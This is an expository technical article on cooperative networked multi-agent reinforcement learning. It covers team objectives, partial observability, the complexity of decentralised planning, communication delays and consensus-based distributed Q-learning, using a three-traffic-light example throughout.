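# Cooperation among networked reinforcement learning agents under limited communication and partial observability

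## What are networked learning agents, and what are they trying to maximise?

Networked multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment and exchange messages over a communication network. The network is a graph whose nodes are the agents and whose links connect the pairs that can exchange messages. Each agent receives its own numerical reward and usually sees only part of the environment, but the agents share the goal of maximising the whole team's reward over time. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the problem without a central controller and lists unmanned vehicles, robotics, power grids and mobile sensor networks among its applications.

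### Three traffic lights

Cars on a one-way road pass three traffic lights, A, B and C, in that order. Each light has a detector that counts only the cars queuing there. B can exchange messages with A and C, but A and C have no link to each other. In network terms, B is A's neighbour, and C is in A's two-hop neighbourhood, the set of agents at most two links away.

The state of this environment is everything that affects what happens next: the queues, the cars travelling between lights, and the current signals. Each light observes only its own queue. Its action is which direction to give green for the next ten seconds, and its reward is minus the number of cars waiting. A policy is the rule by which a light picks actions from the information available to it, often a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The three policies together make up the joint policy. Because the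 lights share no source of randomness, each randomises independently. The joint policy is therefore a product policy, meaning that the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the three separate probabilities.

Research versions have the same parts in larger numbers. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), each of nine lights on a 3×3 grid receives 79 numbers about nearby traffic and signals, picks one of eight signal phases, and earns a reward that depends on the vehicles on its incoming roads. Nine lights with eight phases each have about 134 million joint actions, so treating the grid as one agent soon becomes impractical as lights are added. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) covers networks of up to 196 intersections.

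Turning a light green affects queues for several minutes, so an agent has to weigh later rewards as well as the next one. It does this with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. In the worked example of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops at each step.

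The value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than what the policy would do on average. If light B's expected discounted reward is −50 under its policy, and −46 if it turns the main road green now, then that action has an advantage of 4. Many algorithms in this field are actor-critic methods, which split the learner into a critic and an actor. The critic estimates values from the rewards received. The actor holds the policy, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

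### The team's objective

Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Networked Agents in the Dark*, write what the agents should maximise as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r^{i}_{t+1}\right]$$

Here N is the number of agents, r^i is agent i's reward, θ stands for the parameters of all the policies, and T is the last step of an episode (or infinity if the task never ends). The objective is the expected sum over time of γ^t times the average of the agents' rewards. Some papers use the sum of the rewards instead, which rescales the objective but doesn't change the best joint policy.

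An agent that maximises only its own reward can lower this average. Suppose 8 cars wait at A, 4 at B (all on the stretch of road from A) and 3 at C. If A holds its traffic for one step, the rewards are −8, −4 and −3, an average of −5. If A turns green instead, six cars leave and its reward rises to −2. But those six cars fill the short stretch before B and block the entrance to a side street, where three more cars get stuck waiting for B. B's reward falls to −13, C's stays at −3, and the average drops to −6. A's gain of 6 is smaller than B's loss of 9, but A receives only its own reward, so it learns that green was the better choice.

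Spillover of this kind also hurts controllers that have information about only a small part of the network. In the heavy-traffic simulations of *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025), queues from one intersection spread along corridors and across the region. Controllers with information from one hop away made shortsighted decisions, and those that pooled data from the whole region did best.

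One remedy is to change the rewards. *CoordLight* (2026) penalises each light for the queues on its outgoing lanes as well as its incoming ones, and a light's outgoing lanes are its neighbours' incoming lanes. Under that rule, A scores −12 whether it holds (8 + 4) or releases (2 + 10), so it no longer gains by releasing. But A's reward still leaves out the three cars on the side street, so A has no reason to prefer the choice that is better for the team. A hand-designed reward works only to the extent that its designer has foreseen where harm will occur.

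Networked learning aims at the team average itself, and the formula by which an actor learns makes the obstacle plain. For agent i, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_{\theta^i}J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s)\;A(s,a)\right]$$

where π^i is agent i's policy, a^i its own action and a the joint action. The first factor is how light A's action probabilities respond to A's own parameters, and A can compute it alone once it knows the state. The second factor is the team's advantage. It depends on the rewards of B and C, which A never receives. Lee, He and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, draw the consequence. If everyone receives a common reward and sees the state and all actions, each agent can learn an optimal policy without any exchange. If rewards are private, learning to maximise their sum without coordination is impossible. Methods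 for networked agents therefore estimate the missing factor from neighbours' messages, usually by consensus steps, in which each agent replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

### Discounted or long-run average reward

Several theorems in this field, including those of Zhang and colleagues, concern a different objective, the long-run average reward:

$$J(\pi)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\bar r_{t+1}\right]$$

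with r̄ the average of the agents' rewards at one step. To make the limit well defined, they assume that under any policy the environment can get from every state to every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. The Q-function changes meaning too: it now adds up the amounts by which future rewards exceed the long-run average.

The discounted objective gives more weight to early rewards than to later ones. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that it equals 1/(1 − γ) times an average reward per step, weighted the same way. For γ = 0.99 and ten-second steps, 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps, or about 17 minutes, and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that agents with a discounted objective fail to optimise behaviour on timescales longer than that. For example, a timing plan that makes traffic worse for its first hour and better ever after counts as an improvement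 under the average-reward objective, however small the lasting gain. Under the discounted objective with γ = 0.99, steps after the first hour carry only 2.7% of the total weight, so the plan counts as an improvement only if the later gain per step is more than about 36 times the earlier loss per step.

Researchers still use discounting because it keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite, which makes the mathematics manageable. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that discounting is poorly suited to tasks that never end. Moving γ towards 1 brings the discounted objective closer to the average-reward objective, but it also makes most algorithms that learn discounted values less stable. The two objectives can rank the same two policies differently, so a convergence theorem for one does not prove convergence for the other.

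### The formal model

The discounted problem has a standard formal description, a partially observable Markov game with a changing communication graph. In the version of Varela and colleagues it consists of:

- a fixed set of N agents
- a set of states, and for each agent a set of actions and a set of observations
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ after joint action a in state s
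- a reward function r^i(s, a) for each agent, and the discount factor γ
- a communication graph G_k, whose links may differ from one communication round k to the next

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and joint action. The model is called a "game" because the agents' rewards differ. In this version, the number of links is fixed and the links are placed at random in each round, so information can spread through the whole team over enough rounds.

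The communication graph is separate from the way agents affect one another. On a road the two often coincide, but if the cable between A and B breaks, cars still travel between them even though the agents can no longer exchange messages over it.

If all agents share one reward, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines an agent's policy in a Dec-POMDP as a map from its history of actions and observations to an action. The history matters because a single observation can mislead. For example, a count of five cars at B could mean that traffic is clearing or building up, depending on whether the previous count was ten or zero. A policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history.

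If every light received the team's average reward instead of its own, the traffic problem would become a Dec-POMDP with the same best joint policy. Finding that policy is very hard in general, even for someone who knows exactly how the traffic behaves. Learning would differ from the networked game because each light would receive the average it should maximise, rather than only one agent's contribution to it.

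### How much the agents can see

Authors in this field mean different things by an agent's "local information". Zhang and colleagues keep only the rewards private, so every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions. In the example of the three lights, each junction would have a camera feed of the whole road. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, call this individual observability, because each agent can identify the state from its own observation alone.

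A weaker condition is collective observability, under which the agents' combined observations identify the state, although a single agent's may not. Problems that meet this condition are usually called Dec-MDPs. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of two robots trying to meet on a grid. Each robot knows its own coordinates but cannot see the other robot. The state consists only of the two robots' coordinates, so together they know all of it.

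If the terrain affects how the robots move but neither robot can sense it, even their pooled observations leave the state uncertain. Pynadath and Tambe call this general case collective partial observability. The three traffic lights are another example, because no detector counts the cars travelling between junctions.

The degree of observability limits what messages can achieve. Perfect communication would give every agent the full state under collective observability, but under collective partial observability the agents would still have to infer part of it from their pooled history.

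### Messages during training and messages while acting

Agents can exchange messages while they learn, while they act, or both. During training, a message typically contains something an agent has learned, such as a value estimate or the parameters of its critic. In the scheme of Varela and colleagues, agents exchange messages only between training episodes, and after training each agent acts in isolation. Traffic lights using this scheme would exchange messages overnight and then control the morning rush without communicating.

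Agents can send each other messages about current conditions while they act. Pittsburgh tried this at nine real intersections with a system called SURTRAC. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute developed SURTRAC for city streets whose main flows shift with the time of day. *Smart Urban Signal Networks* describes how each light computes its own schedule of green phases, sends its projected outflow to its downstream neighbours, and repeats the process as often as once a second. SURTRAC plans its schedules and does not learn by reinforcement, but information flows between its lights as it does in the example.

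Pynadath and Tambe split each time step into two stages to model agents that communicate while acting. An agent first observes, sends its message and updates its beliefs using the messages it receives. It then chooses an action. Messages change what teammates believe without directly changing the world. In practice, actions can also convey information. For example, when a platoon of cars reaches traffic signal B, the agent controlling B can infer that signal A was recently green. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication.

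Amato explains that if messages were instant, free and noiseless, it would be optimal for the agents to share all their observations at every step, and the Dec-POMDP would reduce to the problem of a single controller with partial information.

### Three ways to train

The simplest arrangement is to let each light learn independently, without exchanging anything with the others. Each runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own data and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This requires no trainer and no network, and it lets each agent specialise in its role. However, *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the resources required grow linearly with the number of agents and that training usually takes more iterations to settle.

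Light A's environment includes B, which is also learning. Whenever B changes its policy, the same action by A in the same situation starts to have different results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists instability, oscillation and failure to converge among the effects of this non-stationarity, though it also says that independent learning works on simple cooperative tasks. If rewards are private, each independent learner pursues its own reward rather than the team's.

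At the other extreme, in centralised training, one computer sees all agents' data during training, even if the agents later act alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the combination of centralised training and acting alone the dominant approach to cooperative problems. In its actor-critic form, the critic estimates Q(s, a¹, …, a^N) from the full state and all agents' actions, while each actor receives only its own observation. After training, engineers discard the critic and deploy the actors.

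Centralised training became standard for practical reasons. Much training takes place in simulators, where the full state is available. Goldman and Zilberstein had already argued, in the context of planning, that cooperative agents can usually share information freely before they start to act. A critic that receives every agent's actions can distinguish a teammate's new policy from a change in the environment. The trainer can also fit one network to every agent's experience, which makes better use of the data but leaves the agents somewhat less specialised.

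Centralised critics have a smaller advantage than their popularity suggests. Amato reports that centralised and decentralised critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions and often perform alike in experiments, though centralised ones sometimes do worse. A critic that uses every agent's data has more to learn and tends to give noisier updates. But every agent in Amato's comparison receives the joint reward, so the result does not cover a traffic light that receives only its own reward.

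Central training is not always available. Varela and colleagues give the example of power generators that must jointly find the cheapest way to meet demand but want to keep their output and cost curves private, because they also bid against one another. Wireless sensors have little bandwidth and lose packets at random. Zhang and colleagues add that a central controller may be costly to install, becomes a communication bottleneck, and makes the system less robust to attack. Agents that need privacy can still use a server if they can all reach and trust it. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) reviews federated systems in which agents keep their raw data and send only model parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the result.

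Decentralised training has no central trainer, so each agent computes its own updates from its own data and its neighbours' messages. Amato uses "decentralised training" for independent learners and prefers "networked" or "distributed" for agents that communicate. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which an agent learns from local experience, exchanges information with its peers, and uses what it receives to update its own model. Agents may send critic parameters, actor parameters or both, depending on how much they can transmit. After any finite number of rounds, their copies of the parameters still differ somewhat, so they only approximate what a central trainer would compute.

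How close networked agents come to centrally trained ones depends on the algorithm. Varela and colleagues tested independent, networked and centrally trained agents on a pursuit task in which three predators chase a faster prey and only the predator that catches it receives ten points. With actor-critic learners, independent agents reached an average return of 19.1, networked agents 26.1 and centrally trained agents 26.6, and the last two did not differ significantly. With Q-learning, which picks actions directly from an estimated Q-function, networked agents scored 15.8, hardly better than the independent agents' 15.5 and far below the centrally trained agents' 23.3.

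Shaik (2026) reports a stronger result in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*. Agents that train and act with multi-hop messages consistently outperformed strong centrally trained baselines on StarCraft II combat, simulated football and simulated robot control. I don't think this shows that central training itself is worse, because the messaging agents could use teammates' information while acting, whereas a standard centrally trained actor has only its own observation.

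## How hard is the problem even when the agents know how their world works?

Suppose the three traffic lights don't have to learn because an engineer already has a complete model of the road, including the probability of every transition and observation and the reward for every joint action. A computer uses the model to work out a joint policy in advance, and each light then follows its part. Researchers call this planning, as opposed to learning. It is still very hard, mainly because the lights will act on different information.

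### Counting policies

A light's latest queue count can be misleading, so its policy has to map its whole history of observations to an action. The history also helps with coordination, because light B's best action depends on what light A is about to do, and B's past counts are evidence about what A has observed and done.

*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) represents such a policy as a tree. The root holds the first action. Each possible observation has its own branch to the next action, and the tree continues this way until the last step.

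Suppose a light has three actions and its detector gives one of two readings, short queue or long queue. Over three steps the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes. Each node can hold any of the three actions, so the light has 3^7 = 2,187 deterministic policies. A fourth step adds eight nodes, and the number rises to 3^15, about 14 million. Two lights can combine any two trees, which makes about 4.8 million joint policies over three steps and 206 trillion over four. With |A| actions, |Ω| observations and T steps, one agent has

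$$|A|^{\,1+|\Omega|+|\Omega|^2+\dots+|\Omega|^{T-1}}$$

policies, so the number of steps sits in the exponent of an exponent. Counting randomised policies as well would not help the team, because with a shared reward some deterministic joint policy is always among the best.

### Why two agents are harder than one

Having many candidate solutions doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since an algorithm might skip nearly all of them. But in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) showed that no algorithm can make this problem easy in the worst case. They proved that it is NEXP-complete, for any fixed number of agents from two upwards, to decide whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least K over T steps, where T is smaller than the number of states.

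NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Here the solution is a joint policy, and just writing one down can take exponential time. "Complete" means that the question belongs to NEXP and that nothing in NEXP is harder. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP is larger than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. So no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs exists, whether or not P equals NP. An exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, or roughly 2^(2^n) steps for an input of size n.

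Planning is easier for a single agent. The problem is P-complete if the agent sees the full state and PSPACE-complete if it sees only part of it. PSPACE-completeness means that polynomial memory is enough and that known exact algorithms take only exponential time.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether an n by n grid can be filled with tiles of given types, following rules about which types may sit next to each other. In the two-agent task, the environment picks two squares of the grid at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own square. The team loses a point if both agents have the same square but name different tiles, if their squares are adjacent and the tiles break a rule, or if an agent names the wrong tile for the top left corner.

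The team can be sure of losing nothing only if a legal tiling of the whole grid exists. Neither agent knows the other's square, so each must have a tile chosen for every square, and each tile must fit whatever the other agent names. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the environment reveals the positions in just 40 steps, but each agent's policy must contain a tile for more than a million squares. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would only have to choose one legal pair of tiles.

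The same difficulty appears in less artificial problems. A single agent can summarise its history as a belief, a probability for each state. In a team, agent A also needs a probability for each of agent B's possible histories, because B's action depends on its history. B's action also depends on its policy, which the planner is choosing at the same time. The planner can hold B's policy fixed, solve an ordinary single-agent problem for A, then fix A's policy and solve for B. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, point out that this procedure finds a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, but that policy is not, in general, the best one for the team.

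A 2002 journal version of the proof extended the result to two agents whose combined observations identify the state. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that finding a nearly optimal policy stays in the same complexity class. All of these are worst-case results, so a particular traffic network may still be manageable.

### What free messages change

If messages are free, instant and noiseless, a team can act as a single decision maker, because no agent has to guess what its teammates have observed. Pynadath and Tambe prove that no communication policy then does better than sending every observation in full. An agent that has everyone's observations can work out what its teammates would have sent and done under any policy that shares less, so a fully informed team can always act as the less informed team would.

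How much this saves depends on what the observations reveal:

| What the agents observe | Free and complete messages | No messages, or messages at any cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's observation identifies the state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Only the combined observations identify the state | P-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Even the combined observations leave the state uncertain | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |
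| The agents observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The three traffic lights are in the third row. If they could communicate freely, their problem would go from NEXP to PSPACE, and adding detectors for the cars between junctions would then bring it down to P. But a problem in P can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model, which lists every joint action, so even a P-complete problem can be impractical for a large team.

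When sending messages reduces the team's reward, planning is as hard in the worst case as it is without messages. Goldman and Zilberstein explain that the penalty may be so high that the best policy is silence, so an algorithm that handles every penalty must also solve the problem without messages. A team can still gain a lot from exchanging information occasionally, though no theorem shows that planning when to do so is easy.

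They also show that an agent never needs to send more than its latest observation if the agents' combined observations identify the state, all agents exchange messages at the same moment, and every message costs the same.

### How old is a message?

Complete sharing also takes time on a network. Suppose each light passes everything it has received to its neighbours once per step, after acting. B's count from step t reaches A in time for A's action at step t + 1. C's count must cross two links, so A can use it only at step t + 2. In general, an observation that crosses d links is d steps old when the receiving agent acts on it.

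With ten-second steps, A acts on a count from B, one link away, that is 10 seconds old and a count from C, two links away, that is 20 seconds old. Opposite corners of a 3×3 grid are four links apart, so the information each has about the other is 40 seconds old. On a 14×14 grid they are 26 links apart, and the delay is more than four minutes. Sending messages more often shortens the delay, but sending larger ones doesn't. With r exchanges per step, information from an agent d links away is d/r steps old, rounded up.

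The whole team has an observation only once it reaches the agent farthest from its source. If the two most distant agents are D links apart, every agent has the team's full history up to D steps ago, plus some newer data that others may lack. Control theorists study a simpler version called delayed sharing, in which all agents receive all observations and actions after the same number of steps.

### Actions as signals

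Indirect communication through actions makes planning harder still. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a two-step problem that shows how. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, state it as follows. The initial state X₀ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 observes X₀ exactly and adds a push U₁, which makes the state X₁ = X₀ + U₁. Controller 2 observes X₁ plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, and subtracts U₂. They want to minimise

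$$J=k^2\,\mathbb{E}[U_1^2]+\mathbb{E}[(X_1-U_2)^2]$$

Controller 1 therefore has perfect information but is penalized for its pushes, while controller 2 has noisy information but is not penalized for acting. The dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. For a single controller that remembers everything, these features guarantee that a linear rule is optimal.

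In the classic case, σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If controller 1 does nothing, controller 2's best estimate has an expected squared error of 25/26, or about 0.96. If controller 1 cancels X₀ completely, the expected penalty for its pushes is 0.04 × 25 = 1. No linear rule brings the sum of penalty and error below about 0.96.

In Witsenhausen's alternative, Controller 1 pushes the state to +5 whenever X₀ is positive and to −5 whenever it is negative, at a cost of about 0.40. Controller 2 then only has to distinguish two values ten units apart, which it can do almost perfectly, so the total cost stays at about 0.40. Controller 1's push both changes the state and encodes a message in it for Controller 2.

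If controller 1 could instead send X₀ to controller 2 perfectly, the cost would be zero, because controller 2 could subtract it exactly. A noisy channel between the controllers helps much less. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) reports that with such a channel, nonlinear rules can still beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor, at any fixed signal-to-noise ratio. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, conclude that the core difficulty remains even with the extra channel, and find the same advantage for nonlinear rules when the noise is bounded instead of normal.

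The exact optimal rule remained out of reach for decades. Lu and Li have now proved when it is linear. If σ is at most ½, it always is. For larger σ, it is linear only if k is at least

$$k_c=(2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2},\qquad\text{where } \sigma^2q(2-q)(1+q)^2=1 \text{ and } 0<q<1$$

For σ = 5 this threshold is about 1.98, far above the classic k of 0.2. Below the threshold, no optimal rule for controller 1 belongs to the broad class of "tame" functions, which includes every rule made of finitely many polynomial pieces. Neural networks of fixed size with standard activation functions are also tame, so none can represent the optimal rule exactly. A network may still come very close to the optimal cost, since the theorem concerns only exact representation.

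Signalling of this kind stops mattering when messages travel faster than the effects of actions. Lu and Li cite a result by Ho and Chu for linear systems with quadratic costs and normal noise. Linear rules are optimal in these systems if, whenever one controller's action can affect what a second observes, the second also has the information the first acted on. On the road, B's detector registers a platoon from A only when the cars reach it, so a prompt message from A can arrive first.

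### Planning from common information

For agents that share part of their history, Nayyar and colleagues found a way to turn the team's problem into that of a single planner. Take two lights, A and B, each with three actions and two possible readings, and let them share everything with a delay of one step. When they act, both have the full record of readings and actions up to the previous step, and each also has its own current reading. The method works like this:

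1. Imagine a coordinator that sees the shared record but neither of the current readings.
2. From the record, the coordinator computes a probability for every combination of road state and private readings.
3. It then gives each light a prescription, a rule from private readings to actions. One example is "if the queue is long, give the main road green; if it is short, give the side street green". Each light has 3² = 9 possible prescriptions, so the coordinator chooses among 81 pairs.
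4. Each light applies its prescription to its own reading and acts. Both readings and both actions then enter the shared record.
5. The coordinator updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses again.

The coordinator is a single decision maker with partial information, so standard methods apply. The planner starts at the last step, finds the best pair of prescriptions for each set of probabilities, and works backwards. Nobody has to build the coordinator, because both lights have the same record and the same model, so each can compute both prescriptions and follow its own. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same in the coordinator's problem and the original one.

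They illustrate the saving with a one-step problem in which all quantities are binary. Two controllers receive a common observation and one private observation each. A direct search must compare 2⁴ × 2⁴ = 256 joint policies. A coordinator that knows the common observation compares 2² × 2² = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each of the observation's two values, or 32 in total.

The saving shrinks quickly as the delay grows. With a delay of s steps, a light's private information is its last s readings (its recent actions follow from those readings and the earlier prescriptions). With two possible readings per step, each light has 3^(2^s) possible prescriptions. This is 9 for a delay of one step, 81 for two, 6,561 for three and about 43 million for four, the distance between opposite corners of a 3×3 grid. If the agents share nothing, they have no common information, so the coordinator has to choose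 their entire policies in advance.

*Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists other arrangements that researchers have handled with variants of the method, including periodic sharing and belief sharing, in which agents exchange probability estimates of the state. The basic model has a single memory that every agent can access. Data sent over a network fit this model only after reaching the farthest agent.

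### When sharing makes planning manageable

The coordinator's problem remains hard over many steps because the shared record keeps growing. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, keep only the most recent part of it. This works if observations are informative enough that old ones soon add little. Their condition, γ-observability (this γ is not the discount factor), requires that for any two beliefs b and b′ about the state,

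$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^{\top}b-\mathbb{O}^{\top}b'\rVert_1\;\ge\;\gamma\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1$$

Here 𝕆 is the table of probabilities of each joint observation in each state. The condition requires different beliefs to predict noticeably different observations. A noisy sensor that reports the true state with probability γ, and a random state otherwise, meets the condition. The three traffic lights don't, because two states that differ only in the number of cars between junctions produce the same readings, so γ would have to be zero.

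Under this condition, and for several standard patterns of sharing, an approximate Nash equilibrium of the team takes only quasi-polynomial time to compute. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise the team's reward by changing its policy alone. A second algorithm learns one without knowing the model, using a number of samples of the order of

$$(AO)^{\,C\gamma^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\varepsilon}}$$

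where A and O are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, S is the number of states, H the number of steps, ε the permitted error and C a constant. Liu and Zhang also show that both ingredients are necessary. With sharing but no observability, or observability but no sharing, even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard to find.

Quasi-polynomial time is much faster than doubly exponential time, but it is still not fast. A typical example is n^(log₂ n), which for n = 1,000 is about 10^30, compared with 10^9 for n³ and about 10^301 for 2^n. Halving γ, which reflects sensor quality, multiplies the exponent in the sample bound by more than 16. A and O also grow exponentially with the number of agents.

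The team wants the best joint policy, and an equilibrium may fall short of it. To find the best policy, the coordinator has to optimise all the prescriptions together, and Liu and Zhang prove that this step is NP-hard even with two agents. They recover quasi-polynomial time under extra structural assumptions. For instance, it is enough that only one agent at a time affects the state and that each agent's action adds a separate term to the reward. For one-step delayed sharing, they assume that the state splits into one part per agent and that these parts evolve independently. Two neighbouring traffic lights that send cars to each other violate that assumption, so even with good sensors the guarantee would cover only equilibria.

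Longer delays raise a further problem, because the method requires that a given shared record lead to the same beliefs whatever policies the agents have followed. This holds with a one-step delay because the record contains every past action. With a two-step delay, A's last action is missing from the record, and its probability depends on A's policy. For longer delays, Liu and Zhang therefore assume that the agents' actions don't affect the state, or that only one agent's do. The chain of three lights satisfies neither assumption. Altabaa and Yang (2024) allow more general information structures, but they bound only the number of samples and rely on intractable computations.

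### Networks with sparse interactions

Planning also becomes easier if each agent interacts with only a few others. Networked distributed POMDPs (ND-POMDPs), introduced in 2005 with sensor networks in mind, assume this structure. As Zhang and Lesser (2011) define them in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs*, each agent has a local state that only its own actions affect. Another part of the state, such as the position of a moving target, changes regardless of what the agents do. Each agent's observation depends only on its own local state, its own action and that uncontrolled part. The reward is a sum of terms, each of which involves a small group of agents.

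One example is a chain of four sensors with three locations between them. Two adjacent sensors must scan the location between them together to track a target there. Every location always contains a target, and the rewards for tracking them are 50, 60 and 50 along the chain. Independent learners settle on a policy where the two middle sensors scan the middle location, for a reward of 60. Under the best joint policy, each middle sensor instead scans an outer location with the end sensor next to it, for a total reward of 100.

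Because the reward is a sum over groups, a planner can try to write the Q-function as a sum too, with one term per group:

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{l}Q_l(h_l,a_l)$$

Here h_l and a_l are the history and actions of group l alone. Each sensor has five actions (four directions and off), so a pair has 25 joint actions. For any given history, a chain of ten sensors needs nine tables of 25 entries, or 225 numbers, while a single table for the whole team would need almost 10 million. The agents still have to find the joint action with the highest sum, which they can do by exchanging messages within their groups.

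Zhang and Lesser prove that the sum is exact if each group's combined observations identify the uncontrolled part of the state. In that case, their learning method reaches the best policy for a team that communicates while acting. Real sensors miss targets and report false ones, so the condition often fails and the sum becomes an approximation. In simulations where the condition didn't hold, the method still clearly outperformed nearly optimal policies for agents that don't communicate. Zhang and Lesser acknowledge that part of this advantage comes from the communication itself.

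It is less clear how far sparse interactions lower the worst-case complexity. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that planning falls from NEXP-complete to NP-complete if the agents' local states and observations are independent and the combined observations identify the full state. Each agent then needs only its current local state and the time. They left open the case where the combined observations do not identify the full state, and their analysis excludes features that no agent controls, such as moving targets.

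Traffic lights don't fit the ND-POMDP model, because the cars that one light releases join the next light's queue. A planner for a road network has to rely on the weaker assumption that a light's influence fades with distance.

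## How can agents learn the team's value by talking only to neighbours?

Unlike a planner, which has a model of the environment, a learning agent has only its experience, and on a network that experience does not include its teammates' rewards. Networked methods compensate by having agents repeatedly average numbers with their neighbours while they learn.

### The consensus step

Suppose lights A, B and C hold the numbers 9, 0 and 0, and want to find the mean, 3, by repeated consensus steps. They need weights for these averages, and a common choice is Metropolis weights:

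$$c(i,j)=\frac{1}{1+\max(d_i,d_j)}\ \text{ for neighbours } i \text{ and } j,\qquad c(i,i)=1-\sum_{j\neq i}c(i,j)$$

Here d_i is the number of neighbours agent i has in the current round. An agent can compute its weights once its neighbours have told it how many neighbours they have. A and C have one neighbour each and B has two, so both links get a weight of 1/3. A and C give their own numbers a weight of 2/3, and B gives its own number 1/3.

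| Round | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 3 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

The gap shrinks by a factor of 2/3 every round and falls below 0.1 after twelve rounds. C still has 0 after the first round because it is two links away from A.

The mean stays at 3 throughout because the weight is the same in both directions along a link. If each light instead took the plain average of its own number and its neighbours', all three would agree on 2.57, or on 3.86 if B had started with the 9. Learners that used these simpler weights would maximise the wrong objective, with B's reward counting for 3/7 and each of the other lights' rewards for 2/7.

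Averaging also works when links fail some of the time. If only the link between A and B works in the first round, that link gets a weight of 1/2 and the numbers become 4.5, 4.5 and 0. If only the link between B and C works in the second, they become 4.5, 2.25 and 2.25. Part of A's number has reached C, even though the two links never worked in the same round.

### Distributed Q-learning

*QD-Learning* (Kar, Moura and Poor, 2012) combined this averaging with Q-learning. One of its examples is a building with temperature sensors in many rooms and a single controller for the heating. Each sensor has a cost, such as the squared difference between the temperature it measures and the target. The goal is to find the control policy with the lowest discounted cost, averaged over all the sensors. Every sensor observes the full state and the controller's action, but only its own cost.

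Each sensor i keeps a table Q^i(s, a) of expected costs. When action a in state s leads to state s′, it updates the entry for that state and action:

$$Q^i(s,a)\leftarrow Q^i(s,a)-\beta\sum_{j}\big(Q^i(s,a)-Q^j(s,a)\big)+\alpha\Big(c^i+\gamma\min_{a'}Q^i(s',a')-Q^i(s,a)\Big)$$

The sum runs over the sensor's current neighbours and pulls its entry towards theirs. The last term is the ordinary Q-learning update, using the sensor's own cost c^i. The weights α and β both shrink each time the pair (s, a) recurs, but α shrinks faster, so averaging eventually outweighs the Q-learning update.

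The sensors' separate updates add up to a correct update for the team only once their tables nearly agree, because the formula takes a minimum over actions. Suppose one sensor's table contains costs of 0 and 10 for the two actions available in s′, and another's contains 10 and 0. Each sensor expects a future cost of 0, but the averaged table contains 5 and 5, so its minimum is 5.

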